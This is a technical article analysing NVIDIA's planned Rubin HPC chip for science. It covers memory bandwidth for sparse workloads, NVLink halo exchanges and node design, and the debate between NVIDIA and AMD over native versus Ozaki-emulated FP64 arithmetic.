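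NVIDIA could build on the Tensor Memory Accelerator in its recent GPUs, which copies blocks of data into an SM while the cores do other work. NVIDIA improved it in Rubin so that a program can redirect it to a new memory location within a single instruction, which helps with AI models whose weights are spread over many separate blocks. Extending the unit from blocks to single numbers would be a natural next step, though that is a guess about NVIDIA's plans. A gather unit on the GPU would save instructions and cache space, but HBM would still send 32 bytes for every 8 the program wanted. To avoid this, the memory stack itself would have to gather the data.

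**Finer memory access** would let the memory deliver 8 bytes at a time. Intel designed its PIUMA research processor this way for a US defence programme on graph problems, such as tracing links in a network. In the worst case of the sparse-matrix example, traffic would fall from 44 bytes per nonzero to 20. But every request carries a fixed overhead for addressing and error checking, so small requests are inefficient for everything else. Memory makers also build HBM to a common standard with 32-byte access, and NVIDIA would have to persuade them to make a special version for a chip with a much smaller market than AI chips have.

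**Larger caches.** A vector with 10 million double-precision entries takes up 80 megabytes. If it fits in the cache, the scattered reads don't have to go to HBM. AMD's MI300X has 256 megabytes of cache on the package. NVIDIA calls Rubin's main cache large but does not give its size in the architecture article. A bigger cache would also help stencils and work with existing programs. It would not help with a single pass over a list, or with a vector of a billion entries, which needs 8 gigabytes. It would also take up space that NVIDIA could use for cores.

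The column list of a sparse matrix shows which vector entries the program will need next. Prefetching hardware could read ahead in that list and request the entries early, as researchers at MIT and Intel proposed for CPUs in 2015. This removes waiting time but doesn't reduce the amount of data moved, so a program can get closer to its maximum speed, but that maximum stays the same.

Waiting time is a problem at Rubin's bandwidth. If HBM takes 700 nanoseconds to return data, a plausible figure for a large GPU, Rubin must have about 13 megabytes in transit at any moment to receive 19.2 terabytes a second. That is 420,000 requests for 32-byte sectors, or 1,875 for each of its 224 SMs. An SM can hold at most 2,048 threads, so nearly every thread would need a request outstanding all the time. In a sparse-matrix program, a thread can't request a vector entry until the entry's column number has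 arrived, so it must wait twice in a row.

More SMs would help because each would need fewer outstanding requests to fill the same bandwidth. With 391 SMs, each would need only about 1,075. Some programs that are waiting for data but not yet using all the available bandwidth could therefore run faster on Rubin HPC, even if its memory were no faster than Rubin's.

The next table shows what each change could do for the sparse-matrix example, starting from the worst case.

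| Change | Bytes per nonzero | Ceiling (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 0.9 |
| Prefetching | 44 | 0.9, but easier to reach |
| 8-byte access | 20 | 1.9 |
| Whole vector in cache | 12 | 3.2 |
| Whole vector in cache, and 33.5 terabytes a second | 12 | 5.6 |

Even the last row is far below what 50,000 cores could calculate in single precision. To go faster, programmers would have to shrink the data. For instance, if a simulation can tolerate lower accuracy, storing its matrix values in single precision cuts each nonzero from 12 bytes to 8 and raises the ceiling by half.

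The choice of mechanism also determines how much work laboratories would have to do. Larger caches and automatic prefetching would speed up existing programs without changes to their code. A gather unit might need new instructions. ServerNews reported that NVIDIA plans to pair Rubin HPC with CUDA-X, its collections of ready-made routines. Programs that call those libraries could benefit as soon as NVIDIA updates them. Many older scientific codes have their own hand-written loops for sparse matrices and stencils. Their maintainers would have to rewrite those loops or hope that NVIDIA's compiler can recognise the pattern.

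## How will Rubin HPC chips be connected to one another?

Rubin HPC GPUs will exchange data over seventh-generation NVLink, and the only node NVIDIA has described has four GPUs. NVIDIA has not published the speed of the new links. That speed matters little for a simulation that gives each GPU a large piece of a grid, because neighbouring pieces exchange only the data at their surfaces. When the pieces are small, the delay before each transfer takes longer than the transfer itself.

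### What NVLink does

NVLink lets one GPU read and write another GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA calls it a scale-up network, which joins a limited group of GPUs tightly enough to work as a single machine. Scale-out networks, such as InfiniBand and Ethernet, connect servers across a data centre and can reach hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but each GPU gets much less bandwidth. For the current Rubin, NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes a second of bandwidth over NVLink and 0.45 terabytes a second over the scale-out network.

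Simulations need these connections because a large grid doesn't fit in one GPU's memory. The program cuts the grid into blocks and gives one to each GPU. Most cells in a block have all their neighbours in the same block, but a cell on the surface also needs values from another GPU's block. Each GPU therefore keeps a copy of the layer of cells just outside its own block, which programmers call a halo. After every time step the copies are out of date, so the GPUs must send each other their new surface values before they can finish the next step.

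### A cube of a billion cells

Suppose each GPU has a cube with 1,000 cells along each side. One variable, such as temperature, takes 8 bytes per cell, or 8 gigabytes for the whole cube. Each face has a million cells, so the six faces together hold 48 megabytes. At every step the GPU sends 48 megabytes to its neighbours and receives the same amount from them.

NVIDIA's bandwidth figures for NVLink count both directions. Its article on the technology calls the original figure for NVLink 6 "bidirectional", and the H100's advertised 900 gigabytes a second was 450 each way. Rubin's 3 terabytes a second should therefore mean 1.5 out and 1.5 in at the same time, and the exchange takes:

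48 megabytes ÷ 1.5 terabytes a second = 32 microseconds

Someone who took 3 terabytes a second for the one-way speed would get 16 microseconds, half the true minimum.

Even 32 microseconds is short compared with the calculation. To update the variable once, the GPU has to read 8 gigabytes from its own memory and write 8 gigabytes back, which takes at least 833 microseconds on Rubin. The GPU can also calculate during the exchange by sending its surface values first, updating the interior while the data travels, and finishing the surface cells when its neighbours' values arrive. In a cube this size, 99.4% of the cells are in the interior, so the exchange can add almost no time, and faster NVLink would not speed up the program noticeably.

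### When delay matters more than bandwidth

Every transfer also has a fixed delay that doesn't depend on its size. The signal itself needs only about 10 nanoseconds to cross two metres of cable. Most of the delay comes from the software that starts the transfer, the electronics at each end and the signal that tells the receiving GPU its data is ready. A simple formula for the exchange is:

time = fixed delay + data sent ÷ one-way bandwidth

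NVIDIA's article says that NVLink 6 has a third of the delay of alternatives built on ordinary Ethernet, but it doesn't give the delay itself. The table uses an assumed delay of 2 microseconds, a plausible round number, and compares the large cube with one that has 100 cells along each side.

| | 1,000³ cells per GPU | 100³ cells per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one variable | 8 gigabytes | 8 megabytes |
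| Data in the six faces | 48 megabytes | 480 kilobytes |
| Time to read and write every cell | 833 µs | 0.83 µs |
| Time to send the faces | 32 µs | 0.32 µs |
| Fixed delay (assumed) | 2 µs | 2 µs |
| Total exchange | 34 µs | 2.3 µs |

For the small cube, the exchange takes almost three times as long as the calculation, so the GPU can no longer complete it during the calculation. Doubling the bandwidth would shorten the exchange by only 7%, whereas halving the delay would shorten it by 43%. With these numbers, delay and limited bandwidth add the same amount of time to the exchange when the cube has 250 cells along each side.

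Laboratories end up with small cubes when they use more GPUs to get the same answer sooner. If they split the billion-cell cube among 1,000 GPUs, each gets 100³ cells. Each step then takes at least 2.3 microseconds, so the simulation runs at most 360 times as fast as on one GPU, rather than the ideal 1,000 times, even if NVLink could join all the GPUs. The delay recurs at every step because the program can't start one step before it has finished the last.

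Delay also limits reductions across many GPUs, such as the sums in HPCG, because each GPU contributes only 8 bytes. If 4,096 GPUs combine their values in pairs, they need 12 rounds, or 24 microseconds at the assumed delay. NVLink 6 switches can do such sums in the network, saving some rounds. NVIDIA rates this feature at 130 teraflops per 72-GPU rack, but that figure is for 8-bit numbers, a format used for AI.

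### Is NVLink 6 3.6 or 3 terabytes a second?

Rubin's interconnect bandwidth is currently 3 terabytes a second per GPU. NVIDIA originally planned 3.6, which would have doubled the bandwidth for a second generation in a row. An NVIDIA table marked preliminary lists 0.9 for the fourth generation, 1.8 for the fifth and 3.6 for the sixth. In late October 2026 NVIDIA lowered the number along with Rubin's memory bandwidth, reducing the interconnect's gain over Blackwell from 100% to 67%. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported that the company quietly edited the specification sheet. According to ServerNews, the total for a 72-GPU rack fell from 260 to 216 terabytes a second.

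Coverage of Rubin HPC three weeks later still gave both numbers. Lilly used 3 terabytes a second, and TechSpot used 3.6. Deutscher wrote 3.6 terabits a second, which is almost certainly a mistake, because that is only 0.45 terabytes a second. It also happens to be the bandwidth of Rubin's connection to the outside network.

In the same revision, NVIDIA raised the outside network's speed from 0.4 to 0.45 terabytes a second. NVLink was going to be nine times as fast as the outside network but is now less than seven times as fast. This is a loss for AI, but a simulation spread over many small nodes could gain slightly, since much of its traffic leaves the node.

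### What is known about NVLink 7?

NVIDIA has not said how fast the links between Rubin HPC chips will be, but ServerNews cites earlier reports of 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU, the speed NVIDIA first intended for NVLink 6. That would be 20% faster than the links on the current Rubin.

TechSpot noted that earlier roadmaps paired NVLink 7 with much larger groups of GPUs. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, presented a rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages of four dies each and a total NVLink 7 bandwidth of about 1,500 terabytes a second. That is 10.4 terabytes a second per package, nearly three times the figure ServerNews cites, or 2.6 per die. NVIDIA has since reportedly dropped the four-die package, so the old total is a poor guide to Rubin HPC. The planned switches had 144 ports instead of 72, apparently at the same speed per port, so NVLink 7 may mainly connect more GPUs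 and add little speed for each one.

A modest increase in NVLink bandwidth would not fit NVIDIA's "balanced design" very well, because keeping up with the increase in CUDA cores would take about 5.2 terabytes a second per GPU. But 3.6 terabytes a second would be enough if each GPU has a large block of a grid, because the links would then have plenty of spare capacity.

### The four-GPU node

NVIDIA calls the Rubin HPC node an NVL4, the same name as the version with the current Rubin. Each of the node's two boards has one Vera CPU and two GPUs, which gives it more than 100,000 CUDA cores, according to ServerNews.

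NVIDIA says that an NVLink bridge joins the four GPUs in the current NVL4, and that a related connection, NVLink-C2C, joins them to the two CPUs. C2C provides 1.8 terabytes a second per CPU on the current boards, and each CPU can have up to 1.5 terabytes of its own memory. The C2C connection helps older scientific programs that still run some routines on the CPU, because data can move quickly between the CPUs and GPUs.

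A bridge is simpler than the NVL72's network, which uses 36 switch chips and 5,000 cables to let any GPU reach any other at the same speed. A bridge links only four GPUs, so each can connect directly to the other three. If a Rubin GPU divides its bandwidth equally among them, it can send 0.5 terabytes a second to each, enough to deliver one 8-megabyte face of the large cube in 16 microseconds.

If the four cubes in a node form a square, however, each touches two others and has four faces on the outside, so in a large simulation two-thirds of the edge data has to cross the outside network. Assuming the NVL4 has the same network connection per GPU as the NVL72, each GPU can send 0.225 terabytes a second over that network, so sending the data for its four outer faces takes 142 microseconds. This is more than four times as long as sending all six faces over NVLink at full speed, but well below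 the 833 microseconds that the calculation takes.

### Why does AI use 72 GPUs?

Many large AI models use a design called mixture of experts. Parts of these models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) goes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, sends each token to eight of 256 experts in most of its layers. The experts take up too much memory for one GPU, so operators spread them over many. NVIDIA says this makes communication between all the GPUs "a critical requirement at scale".

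The pattern differs from a simulation's in two ways. A block of air always has the same neighbours, so a programmer can put adjacent blocks on the same node, whereas a language model selects its experts again for each token, and they may be on any GPU. If the experts fill 72 GPUs evenly, 68 out of every 72 transfers would leave a group of four. The model also can't continue with a token until the experts' results come back, so slow transfers delay the answer. NVIDIA, which sells NVLink, found in tests and simulations of three large models that NVLink let them generate text 2.3 times as fast, in the best case, as the leading off-the-shelf Ethernet did.

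A 72-GPU rack would help the simulation with large cubes much less. In a block of three by four by six, only a quarter of the cubes' faces are on the outside, compared with two-thirds in a group of four. But each corner cube still has three outer faces, which take 107 microseconds to send, and its neighbours have to wait for it. The slowest exchange therefore falls from 142 microseconds to 107, and either one can finish during the calculation.

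The largest simulations would need more GPUs than one rack holds. El Capitan has about 44,500 processors in nodes of four, and Frontier also has four GPU packages per node, so many scientific programs already suit four-processor nodes. A laboratory testing thousands of candidate materials can run each simulation on its own GPU or node, without sending data between them. Four current Rubin GPUs have 1.15 terabytes of HBM, enough for ten variables on a grid with about 2,400 points along each side. For both kinds of work, the switches and cables of a 72-GPU rack would add cost and use power without saving much time.

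Some simulations would benefit from a larger group. Certain weather and turbulence models use Fourier transforms, which describe a whole field as a sum of waves. Every wave depends on every point, so the GPUs have to reshuffle nearly all their data, not just the data at the surfaces of their blocks. For the billion-cell cube, each GPU sends almost 8 gigabytes per reshuffle, which takes about 5 milliseconds within an NVL72 and about 35 over the outside network. Simulations with small blocks would also benefit, because NVLink has a shorter delay than the outside network. NVIDIA has not said whether it will also sell Rubin HPC in groups larger than four.

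## How much double-precision arithmetic does a scientific chip need?

The current Rubin's 33 teraflops of native FP64 are more than enough for the memory-bound routines that NVIDIA wants Rubin HPC to speed up. Programs that do many calculations on each number they fetch could benefit from more. Those that mostly multiply matrices can get the extra speed by emulating FP64 on Tensor Cores, while the rest depend on native FP64 circuits. NVIDIA has not said how fast Rubin HPC will be at native or emulated FP64.

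### Why do simulations use FP64?

Suppose a simulation keeps time by adding 0.1 seconds at every step. After ten million steps, its clock should read 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. In single precision it reads 1,087,937, which is about a day too much. Once the total passes 524,288, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the computer effectively rounds each 0.1 to 0.125. These errors are all in the same direction, so they don't average out. In double precision the final clock reading is wrong by less than a thousandth of a second.

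Some problems also magnify existing errors. The condition number of a system of equations is the largest factor by which solving it can magnify a small relative error in its inputs. With a condition number of ten billion, a program can lose ten digits of accuracy, which would leave about six in double precision and none in single precision.

AMD, which sells GPUs with fast native FP64, argues that rounding errors in a climate model can cascade and make its predictions inaccurate. But the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its daily forecasts in single precision, as NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* points out. When NVIDIA ran part of that forecasting software in TF32, which has only about three decimal digits of precision, the errors in wind speed were so large that the company left them off its charts. How much precision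 a simulation needs depends on the equations, how long it runs and how accurate the answer has to be.

### NVIDIA's native FP64 speed since 2022

A GPU can have two native FP64 speeds. The vector speed applies to ordinary arithmetic on the CUDA cores, and the matrix speed applies to matrix multiplication on the Tensor Cores. A program that updates a grid one point at a time gets only the vector speed.

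| GPU | Vector FP64 (teraflops) | Native matrix FP64 (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 34 | 67 |
| B200, Blackwell | about 40 | about 40 |
| B300, Blackwell Ultra | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Rubin (2026) | 33 | about 32 |

The Blackwell figures come from *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) by Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the supercomputing centre of RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs Fugaku. For Rubin, a specification table by Lockwood lists 33 teraflops for vector work but gives no figure for native matrix work. The 32 in the table above is calculated from NVIDIA's claims that emulation on Rubin reaches 175 teraflops and is 5.5 times as fast as native matrix multiplication.

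Native FP64 matrix speed has halved since the H100, while vector speed is almost the same. Uchino (2026), in slides for the ISC supercomputing conference, described FP64 performance as falling since the H100's generation. The same month, Schilling (2026) wrote in a headline in *Blackwell-Hardware in der Auslieferung* that Rubin's FP64 performance was higher again. The two use different baselines. Rubin's FP64 speed is about 25 times that of Blackwell Ultra, but lower than that of the original Blackwell.

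NVIDIA also advertises FP64 by the rack, which can mislead. Design & Reuse's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers World-Class Supercomputers for Science* (2026), a copy of NVIDIA's June release, lists 5 petaflops of native FP64 in a single rack. That would take about 150 GPUs at 33 teraflops each. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 would provide only 2.4 petaflops.

Double-precision (FP64) circuits take up a lot of space on a chip, and AI models hardly use them. A double-precision multiplier multiplies two 53-bit numbers, while a single-precision one multiplies two 24-bit numbers. In the simplest design, a multiplier's size grows with the product of the two numbers' lengths, so the double-precision version is about five times as large.

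Memory bandwidth rose from 3.35 terabytes a second on the H100 to 19.2 on Rubin. A program had to do about ten operations per byte to keep all the H100's FP64 units busy, but needs only 1.7 on Rubin. Most simulations never came close to the H100's full FP64 speed, so they gained more from the extra bandwidth than they would have from faster arithmetic.

Blackwell Ultra has too little double-precision arithmetic for some programs. Matsuoka gives the example of a stencil that does half an operation per byte, which should make it memory-bound. The B300's memory, at 8 terabytes a second, could supply enough data for the stencil to run at 4 teraflops, but the chip's FP64 units limit it to 1.3.

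### How does the Ozaki scheme work?

Emulation builds one high-precision result out of many low-precision operations. NVIDIA's version uses the Ozaki scheme, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. In *DGEMM on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit*, Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota (2023) adapted the scheme to Tensor Cores that multiply 8-bit integers (INT8). Their version beat NVIDIA's own double-precision matrix multiplication (DGEMM) on consumer GPUs, which have little native FP64, and made a simulation of quantum circuits up to 4.3 times as fast.

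A decimal example shows the idea. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers, and the task is 1,234 × 5,678.

1. Split each number into two-digit slices: 12 and 34, and 56 and 78.
2. Multiply every slice of one number by every slice of the other. This gives 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652, all exact.
3. Scale each product according to where its slices stood, and add: 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652.

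Splitting each number into two slices requires four products, and three slices require nine. The last product contributes least, and omitting it would give 7,004,000, an error of 0.04%.

To multiply two matrices, the GPU first scales each row of the first and each column of the second by a power of two, so that the entries become large whole numbers on a common scale. It puts the top seven bits of every entry into one INT8 matrix, the next seven into another, and so on, using the eighth bit for the sign. The Tensor Cores then multiply pairs of these slice matrices. The GPU scales the results, adds them in higher precision and reverses the original scaling.

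The multiplications are exact because the Tensor Cores add up INT8 products as 32-bit integers, which don't round. The largest possible product is 128 × 128 = 16,384, so about 131,000 of them fit before the total overflows. Software has to split longer sums.

An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, which fill eight slices. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other would take 64 matrix products. Leaving out the 28 that affect only digits FP64 would round away reduces this to 36. The survey *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) gives the requirement as about eight to eleven slices, which would mean 36 to 66 products.

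The number of slices varies because the numbers in a row share a common scale. If a row contains both 1,234 and 0.5678, the slices must cover eight decimal digits instead of four to keep every digit of both. The wider the range of values in a row, the more slices the GPU needs and the slower emulation becomes. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, therefore examines the data before each multiplication, chooses the number of bits, and uses the native circuits if emulation would not help. In a talk on NVIDIA's plans, Bayraktar (2025) presented this fallback as the guarantee that results would always be correct.

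### How does Ozaki Scheme II differ?

In 2025, Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura (2025), in *Ozaki Scheme II*, replaced the slices with remainders. To multiply 23 by 34 this way, choose three divisors that have no common factors, such as 7, 11 and 13:

| Divisor | Remainder of 23 | Remainder of 34 | Product | Remainder of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 2 |

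The right answer, 782, is the only whole number from 0 to 1,000 that leaves remainders of 5, 1 and 2. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a unique answer below the product of the divisors, here 1,001. The program finds it by multiplying each remainder by a fixed weight and adding the results: 5 × 715 + 1 × 364 + 2 × 924 = 5,787. Dividing 5,787 by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 782.

In the matrix version, the GPU again scales the entries to whole numbers. For each divisor, it then calculates a matrix of remainders from each input matrix and multiplies the two on the Tensor Cores. It reconstructs the result from these products. With divisors of up to 256, the remainders fit in INT8.

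Scheme II needs one matrix product per divisor, so doubling the number of digits doubles the work. In Scheme I it quadruples the work, because every slice of one matrix has to be multiplied by every slice of the other. The number of divisors depends on how large the answer can get. The sum of 4,096 products of 53-bit numbers can take 119 bits, including the sign, and each divisor covers a little under eight bits, so 16 divisors are enough.

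| Method | Low-precision matrix products |
|---|---|
| Scheme I, eight slices, every product | 64 |
| Scheme I, eight slices, smallest products left out | 36 |
| Scheme I, eleven slices, smallest products left out | 66 |
| Scheme II with INT8 (survey's range) | 15 to 19 |
| Scheme II with FP8 (Matsuoka's model) | 37 |

FP8, an 8-bit format for numbers with fractions, needs more products than INT8 because some of its bits hold the exponent, leaving fewer for digits. FP8 matters because NVIDIA has been cutting INT8 speed along with FP64 speed in its newest AI chips.

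Emulation saves time only if the low-precision units are much faster than the native double-precision ones. Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura also ran both schemes on a laptop processor, which lacks that advantage. For matrices with 8,000 rows and columns, native DGEMM was about 28 times as fast as Scheme II with 19 divisors, which was nearly twice as fast as Scheme I with eight slices. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, Scheme II was slower than Scheme I. The survey reports 71.1 teraflops for Scheme II with 14 divisors on a GPU whose native DGEMM reached 60.9, a gain of just 17%. Among NVIDIA's chips in the table above, only the H100 has native matrix units that fast.

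### How well does emulation work on Rubin?

In January 2026 NVIDIA gave Rubin a peak of 200 teraflops for emulated FP64 matrix multiplication, six times its native speed. Three days before announcing Rubin HPC, NVIDIA (2026) added Scheme II to cuBLAS and published results:

| GPU | Emulated DGEMM, up to (teraflops) | Compared with native |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin (in an NVL72) | 175 | 5.5 times |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 147 | 3.9 times |
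| RTX PRO 6000 | 37 | not given |

Rubin's 175 teraflops is 12.5% below the January figure and only 19% above Blackwell's result, although Rubin is a much faster AI chip. The cut in INT8 speed may be one reason. Lockwood's table lists Rubin at 250 trillion INT8 operations a second. If each DGEMM takes 16 INT8 products, that would allow less than 16 teraflops, half of Rubin's native speed, so Rubin must be getting most of its 175 teraflops some other way. NVIDIA mentions a new number format on Rubin, TI16, that speeds up both Ozaki schemes.

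*EmuGEMM* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) reports reaching 3,654 trillion INT8 operations a second on Blackwell, or 81% of the peak. Dividing the full peak by 16 products gives about 280 teraflops, so cuBLAS reaches roughly half of what the multiplications alone would allow. Much of the remaining time probably goes to converting and moving numbers. Lu and colleagues found that the biggest bottleneck in existing programs was repeatedly writing intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and reading them back. Their own software keeps these results on the chip.

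Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, worked out how to choose the divisors that minimize the number of products a given low-precision format needs. The resulting programs ran up to 83 times as fast as native FP64 on the B300. The B300's native FP64 is so slow that 83 times its speed is only about 100 teraflops.

NVIDIA's November release also included a faster way to multiply matrices of complex numbers, which have two parts and are common in physics. The method, called 2M, takes two ordinary matrix multiplications instead of the usual four. On Rubin, it made the matrix multiplications in BerkeleyGW, a materials science program, 6.6 times as fast as native ones.

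Emulation speeds up whole programs less than it speeds up their matrix multiplications. In NVIDIA's test of a quantum chemistry calculation, emulation on Rubin doubled the overall speed in full FP64. A program that spends 60% of its time on matrix multiplication would run about twice as fast if that part became 5.5 times faster, while a program that spends 10% of its time on it would run only 9% faster.

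NVIDIA's accuracy tests came out well. In an earlier test on Quantum Espresso, another materials program, the default settings gave the same results as native FP64 and ran 1.5 times as fast. With only 39 bits per number, the program ran almost three times as fast and its results still agreed to 12 digits. That test used an RTX PRO 6000, which has very little native FP64, so the speedup would be smaller on a chip with more. The test also suggests that some programs use FP64 without needing its full precision.

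These are a vendor's tests on programs that suit the method, and there is less independent evidence. *Error Analysis of Matrix Multiplication Emulation Using Ozaki-II Scheme* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis of the rounding errors in Scheme II's more careful mode, but it comes from the scheme's inventors. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has a project to find out when cuBLAS emulation is safe and when its overhead is too high. The project's description, *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*, singles out the range of values in the matrices as something to test, because a common scale handles wide ranges poorly.

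### What does AMD object to?

AMD's main objection is that most scientific programs don't multiply large matrices. In January interviews summarised by TechBriefly (2026), AMD fellow Nicholas Malaya estimated that emulation does little for 60 to 70% of HPC workloads. These rely on vector arithmetic, for which Rubin provides 33 teraflops, not 200. By SC26 AMD had gone further, saying that Ozaki schemes suit fewer than 10% of workloads, according to *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC with its MI430X* (Kampman, 2026). The two estimates may use different criteria, since a program can gain something from emulation without being a good fit for it. AMD has a commercial interest in both estimates because its MI430X competes on native FP64.

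Dan Ernst, NVIDIA's senior director of supercomputing products, answered that extra teraflops are not always useful, because memory bandwidth often determines actual speed. He cited the HPCG benchmark, where machines without GPUs often do well. Rubin's memory bandwidth limits sparse matrix-vector multiplication to 3.2 teraflops, which supports his point, since neither emulation nor more native FP64 would raise that limit.

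Ernst's answer doesn't cover programs that do a lot of arithmetic without multiplying matrices, such as combustion models, and AMD's objection holds for these. Suppose a combustion model tracks 30 substances and 100 reactions in each cell, and calculating each reaction's rate takes about 20 operations. The GPU reads and writes 480 bytes per cell and does about 2,000 operations, or roughly four per byte. Rubin's memory could supply data fast enough for 80 teraflops, but its FP64 units can do only 33. Some financial simulations are even less limited by memory, because each random market history needs very little data.

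AMD also objects that emulation uses more memory. Malaya said in January that it needs about twice the usual amount, and AMD said three times at SC26. The switch from Scheme I to Scheme II could explain the difference. An FP64 number takes 8 bytes. Scheme I's eight INT8 slices add 8 more, doubling the total, and Scheme II's 16 remainders add 16, tripling it. Lockwood, in *Ozaki scheme*, considers this a real drawback because memory capacity already limits many scientific programs.

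Ernst conceded that emulation can use more memory, but said the overhead applies to one operation at a time, not to the whole application, and that the matrices are typically a few gigabytes. For two matrices with 20,000 rows and columns, the remainders would take 12.8 gigabytes, or 4% of Rubin's memory. A program that fills nearly all of the memory with one matrix would have more trouble, although software can convert such a matrix in smaller blocks.

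The dispute over accuracy is harder to settle. Malaya said that emulation works well on benchmarks such as the TOP500's, whose equations have a low condition number, but starts to break down on materials science and combustion codes, where condition numbers are higher. Ernst said NVIDIA had found in its studies that emulation was at least as accurate as Tensor Cores with native FP64. Both could be right. With a fixed number of slices, small entries that share a row with very large ones lose digits, and a badly conditioned problem can magnify the loss. cuBLAS avoids this by adding bits, so a difficult matrix should mainly make NVIDIA's version slower, provided that cuBLAS detects the difficulty.

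Malaya's remaining complaint was that emulation doesn't follow every rule of the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic. For instance, the standard distinguishes positive from negative zero and has special codes for infinity and invalid results. Ernst replied that few scientists care about the sign of a zero and that NVIDIA has added checks for the special codes.

AMD has not ruled out emulation. It was testing the method on its own MI355X, and Malaya suggested that the field assemble a set of real applications to compare the two approaches. Malaya thought the most persuasive evidence would be two versions of a program that give the same answer, with the emulated one running faster.

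### Could a scientific chip do without native FP64?

Matsuoka's paper, first published in June 2026, goes much further than NVIDIA in its claims for emulation. It argues that FP8 Tensor Cores can do most of the matrix work in simulations at FP64-level accuracy, including in memory-bound programs. On a chip like the B300, native FP64 is so slow that it limits even programs that are normally memory-bound. Emulation would speed up the arithmetic enough to make memory the bottleneck again.

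Three NVIDIA engineers, including Bayraktar, reviewed the paper and found that it had left out a large amount of computation. Before the Tensor Cores can start, the GPU's ordinary integer circuits have to convert every FP64 number into remainders. This adds relatively little work when the GPU multiplies two large matrices, because it uses each number thousands of times, but when it multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector, it uses each matrix entry only once. Matsuoka now puts the break-even point for a similar case, a full matrix times a vector, at about seven integer instructions per remainder. With the 12 divisors in Matsuoka's model, that is 84 instructions to prepare one number for a single multiplication and addition.

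The September revision incorporates the correction and, with current software, goes back to native FP64 for sparse matrix-vector multiplication. It also makes an exception for three-dimensional Fourier transforms. On a grid with 1,024 points along each side, emulation on a B300 would take 63 to 87 milliseconds, while memory bandwidth would allow 12.9. Emulation would still be somewhat faster than the B300's native FP64. Lockwood describes how NVIDIA avoids the problem in some fluid simulations by replacing the Fourier transform with matrix multiplications and emulating those.

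NVIDIA's engineers say emulation suits sparse work poorly, and their view is somewhat credible because NVIDIA would benefit if laboratories accepted emulation. But they did not show that sparse work needs much native FP64, and a tenth of Rubin's FP64 units would be enough for the sparse example. Matsuoka also proposes adding a small circuit, which no existing chip has, to convert numbers to remainders as the GPU copies them. This would remove most of the overhead.

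For large matrices, Matsuoka estimates that FP8 multiplication alone would allow 473 teraflops on Rubin, which is its FP8 speed of 17.5 petaflops divided by 37 products. Conversion would reduce this to about 235 teraflops. NVIDIA's figure of 175 teraflops is lower still, so better software may be able to increase the speed.

AMD rejected the paper's conclusion. TechNews' *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略* (2026) reported that Joseph George, who heads AMD's AI and supercomputing business, said the company would not give up FP64 in the near term because several industries can't compromise on precision. The remaining disagreement is mostly about programs like the combustion model, which need fast arithmetic but do little of it as matrix multiplication. Matsuoka's argument is mainly about matrix work, so it has little bearing on them.

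### How much FP64 might Rubin HPC have?

Rubin HPC's FP64 speed will depend on how many of its CUDA cores NVIDIA pairs with FP64 circuits. Vector FP64 runs at half the speed of single precision on the H100 and Blackwell, and at a quarter on Rubin. Two hypothetical scenarios for Rubin HPC use these ratios, both assuming 50,000 cores at Rubin's clock rate.

If NVIDIA keeps Rubin's FP64 rate per core, the speed grows with the number of cores:

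33 teraflops × 50,000 ÷ 28,672 ≈ 58 teraflops

If NVIDIA goes back to the H100's ratio, the chip would do twice as much FP64 per core. Half of the estimated 227 teraflops in single precision is about 113. (This is slightly less than twice 58 because Rubin's 33 is a rounded figure.)

A laboratory's gain would depend on the program and the memory bandwidth. The table compares the seven-point stencil, assuming full reuse of data, with the combustion model at two bandwidths. The first is Rubin's current bandwidth, and the second is the 33.5 terabytes a second that Rubin HPC would need to keep Rubin's ratio of memory bandwidth to single-precision speed.

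| Native FP64 (teraflops) | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Stencil (teraflops) | Combustion model (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (current Rubin) | 19.2 | 15.6 | 33 |
| 58 (hypothetical) | 19.2 | 15.6 | 58 |
| 58 (hypothetical) | 33.5 | 27 | 58 |
| 113 (hypothetical) | 19.2 | 15.6 | 80 |
| 113 (hypothetical) | 33.5 | 27 | 113 |

The stencil gains only from the extra bandwidth, and even with 33.5 terabytes a second it would need no more FP64 speed than Rubin has today. The combustion model gains mainly from extra FP64. The four kinds of routine NVIDIA highlighted all behave like the stencil or need even less FP64. A company designing the chip around those routines would have little reason to include 113 teraflops.

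FP64 throughput could also be lower than 58 teraflops. NVIDIA could reach 50,000 cores by adding only single-precision units, which would leave FP64 at 33 teraflops, or it could cut FP64 further, as it did with Blackwell Ultra. Even the high estimate of 113 teraflops would be well short of AMD's target for the MI430X, which heise online's *Back to basics* gives as more than 200 teraflops without emulation.

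Emulated speed is even harder to predict because it depends on the Tensor Cores. If Rubin HPC had 391 of Rubin's SMs with their Tensor Cores unchanged, its emulated DGEMM speed would be about 305 teraflops, compared with Rubin's 175. With smaller Tensor Cores, its emulated speed could fall below Rubin's.

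## Why make one GPU for AI and another for science?

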